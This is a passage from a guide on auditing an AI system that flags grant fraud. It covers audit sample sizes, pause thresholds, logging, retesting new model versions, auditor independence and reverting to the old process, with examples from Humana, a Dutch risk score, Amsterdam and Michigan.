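| 300 | 0 | 94 | 46% | 600 hours |
| 1,500 | 0 | 19 | 81% | 3,000 hours |
| 1,500 | 3 | 49 | 62% | 3,000 hours |

If the fund's assumption is right, the result in the third row is more likely, because with 20 missed cases among 9,425, the sample would contain about three. The larger audit would take as long as 47 full investigations, nearly a third of what the investigators can do in a year. Five yearly samples of 300 would work as well only if neither the model nor the common kinds of fraud changed much over the five years.

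These limits also hold only if a two-hour check always detects misconduct. If it detects only half of the real cases, finding no misconduct in a sample of 300 is consistent with about 187 missed cases and a recall of 30%. The auditors should test the check on grants with known misconduct before relying on it.

### What to log and when to stop

Before seeing any results, the fund should decide which ones would lead it to stop the system, because after several years of work people will always be able to argue for another few months. The limits below are examples that a fund would adjust to its own caseload.

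| What to log | Result that should pause the system |
| --- | --- |
| Model version, prompt, settings and threshold for every output | Any output from a version that nobody has tested |
| Each time an official overrides the AI, with the reason | No overrides in 200 files, although audits find errors in them |
| Reversals on appeal, with their cause | Two in a year that trace back to the same AI error |
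| Wrong flags by language, country and size of grantee | One group's rate is 1.5 times another's, and chance is an unlikely explanation |
| Time spent on each file | A typical review takes 12 minutes when a proper one takes 40 |
| Audits of unflagged grants | Two or more cases of misconduct in 300 |

One result should stop the system immediately: a suspension or debarment that took effect without a named person having examined the evidence.

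An audit needs to draw on more than one log. In a US lawsuit against the health insurer Humana, patients allege that staff who departed from an algorithm's predictions were disciplined or dismissed, and that over 90% of denied claims were reversed on appeal. A judge summarised these allegations, which are unproven, in *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025). If they are true, the algorithm would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only how often staff overrode it, despite the high rate of reversals on appeal.

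The fund may not know which groups to compare. Between 2012 and 2023, a Dutch agency chose which students to check for improper grants using a simple risk score that contributed to indirect discrimination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a tool that looks for affected groups without using data on ethnicity. The most affected cluster contained more students in vocational education who lived close to their parents. The tool can show an auditor where to look, but the auditor would still have to find out why those students stood out.

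A limit that rarely raises a false alarm will also miss many real problems. Suppose auditors check 300 unflagged grants and pause the system if they find two or more missed cases. If the model has missed 20 cases in total, there is about a 13% chance that they will pause it unnecessarily. If it has missed 94, which is a serious problem, there is about an 80% chance that they will pause it. Raising the limit to three would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 2%, but would also cut the chance of detecting the serious problem to 58%. Two is the better limit if a pause means a few weeks of extra checks, but three may be better if it means closing the programme.

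### Why a new version needs a new test

Vendors regularly replace their models, and a version that is better on average can be worse at something the fund needs. Suppose the old version gets 360 of 400 test files right and the new one gets 372. The new version may have corrected 24 old errors and introduced 12 new ones. If nine of those 12 involve invoices in Portuguese, the fund shouldn't use the new version for Portuguese-speaking grantees.

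Thresholds don't carry over from one version of the model to the next, because a score of 0.56 may correspond to a very different risk in each. Reviewers also get used to a model's typical mistakes and may not notice new ones. Even rewording a prompt can change the output, so the fund should treat a reworded prompt as a new version.

For a small change, it may be enough to rerun the closed cases and do a short shadow test. If the new version changes what officials see or which cases reach them, the fund should run another pilot. The fund should keep some test cases hidden from the developers, who could otherwise tune the system to pass. It should also keep the old version available until the new one has passed, if the vendor allows it.

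### Who should audit

The people who built, bought or manage the system shouldn't choose the sample or judge the results, since they have a reason to hope for good ones. A large institution can use its internal audit office for routine checks and bring in outsiders every year or two. Two small funds could audit each other. In either case, the auditors need the original files, the logs and the right to report to the board without the managers' approval.

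Auditors need access to a system's data even if experts have already approved it. Amsterdam's data protection officer, a city privacy commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check before the pilot. The city later ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them only totals, which protected applicants' privacy but meant the journalists had to trust the city to some extent. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, a problem a fund could avoid by saving its code, data and test results at each stage.

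The fund also needs to plan for staff to return to the old process if it stops using the system. Auditors should already have tested that process, because it may have problems nobody knows about. Before the system goes live, the fund should also name the person who will reopen past decisions after a stop. Michigan switched off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but didn't finish reviewing the old cases until August 2017. The fund should suspend any penalties or repayments under review until the reviewer has finished.
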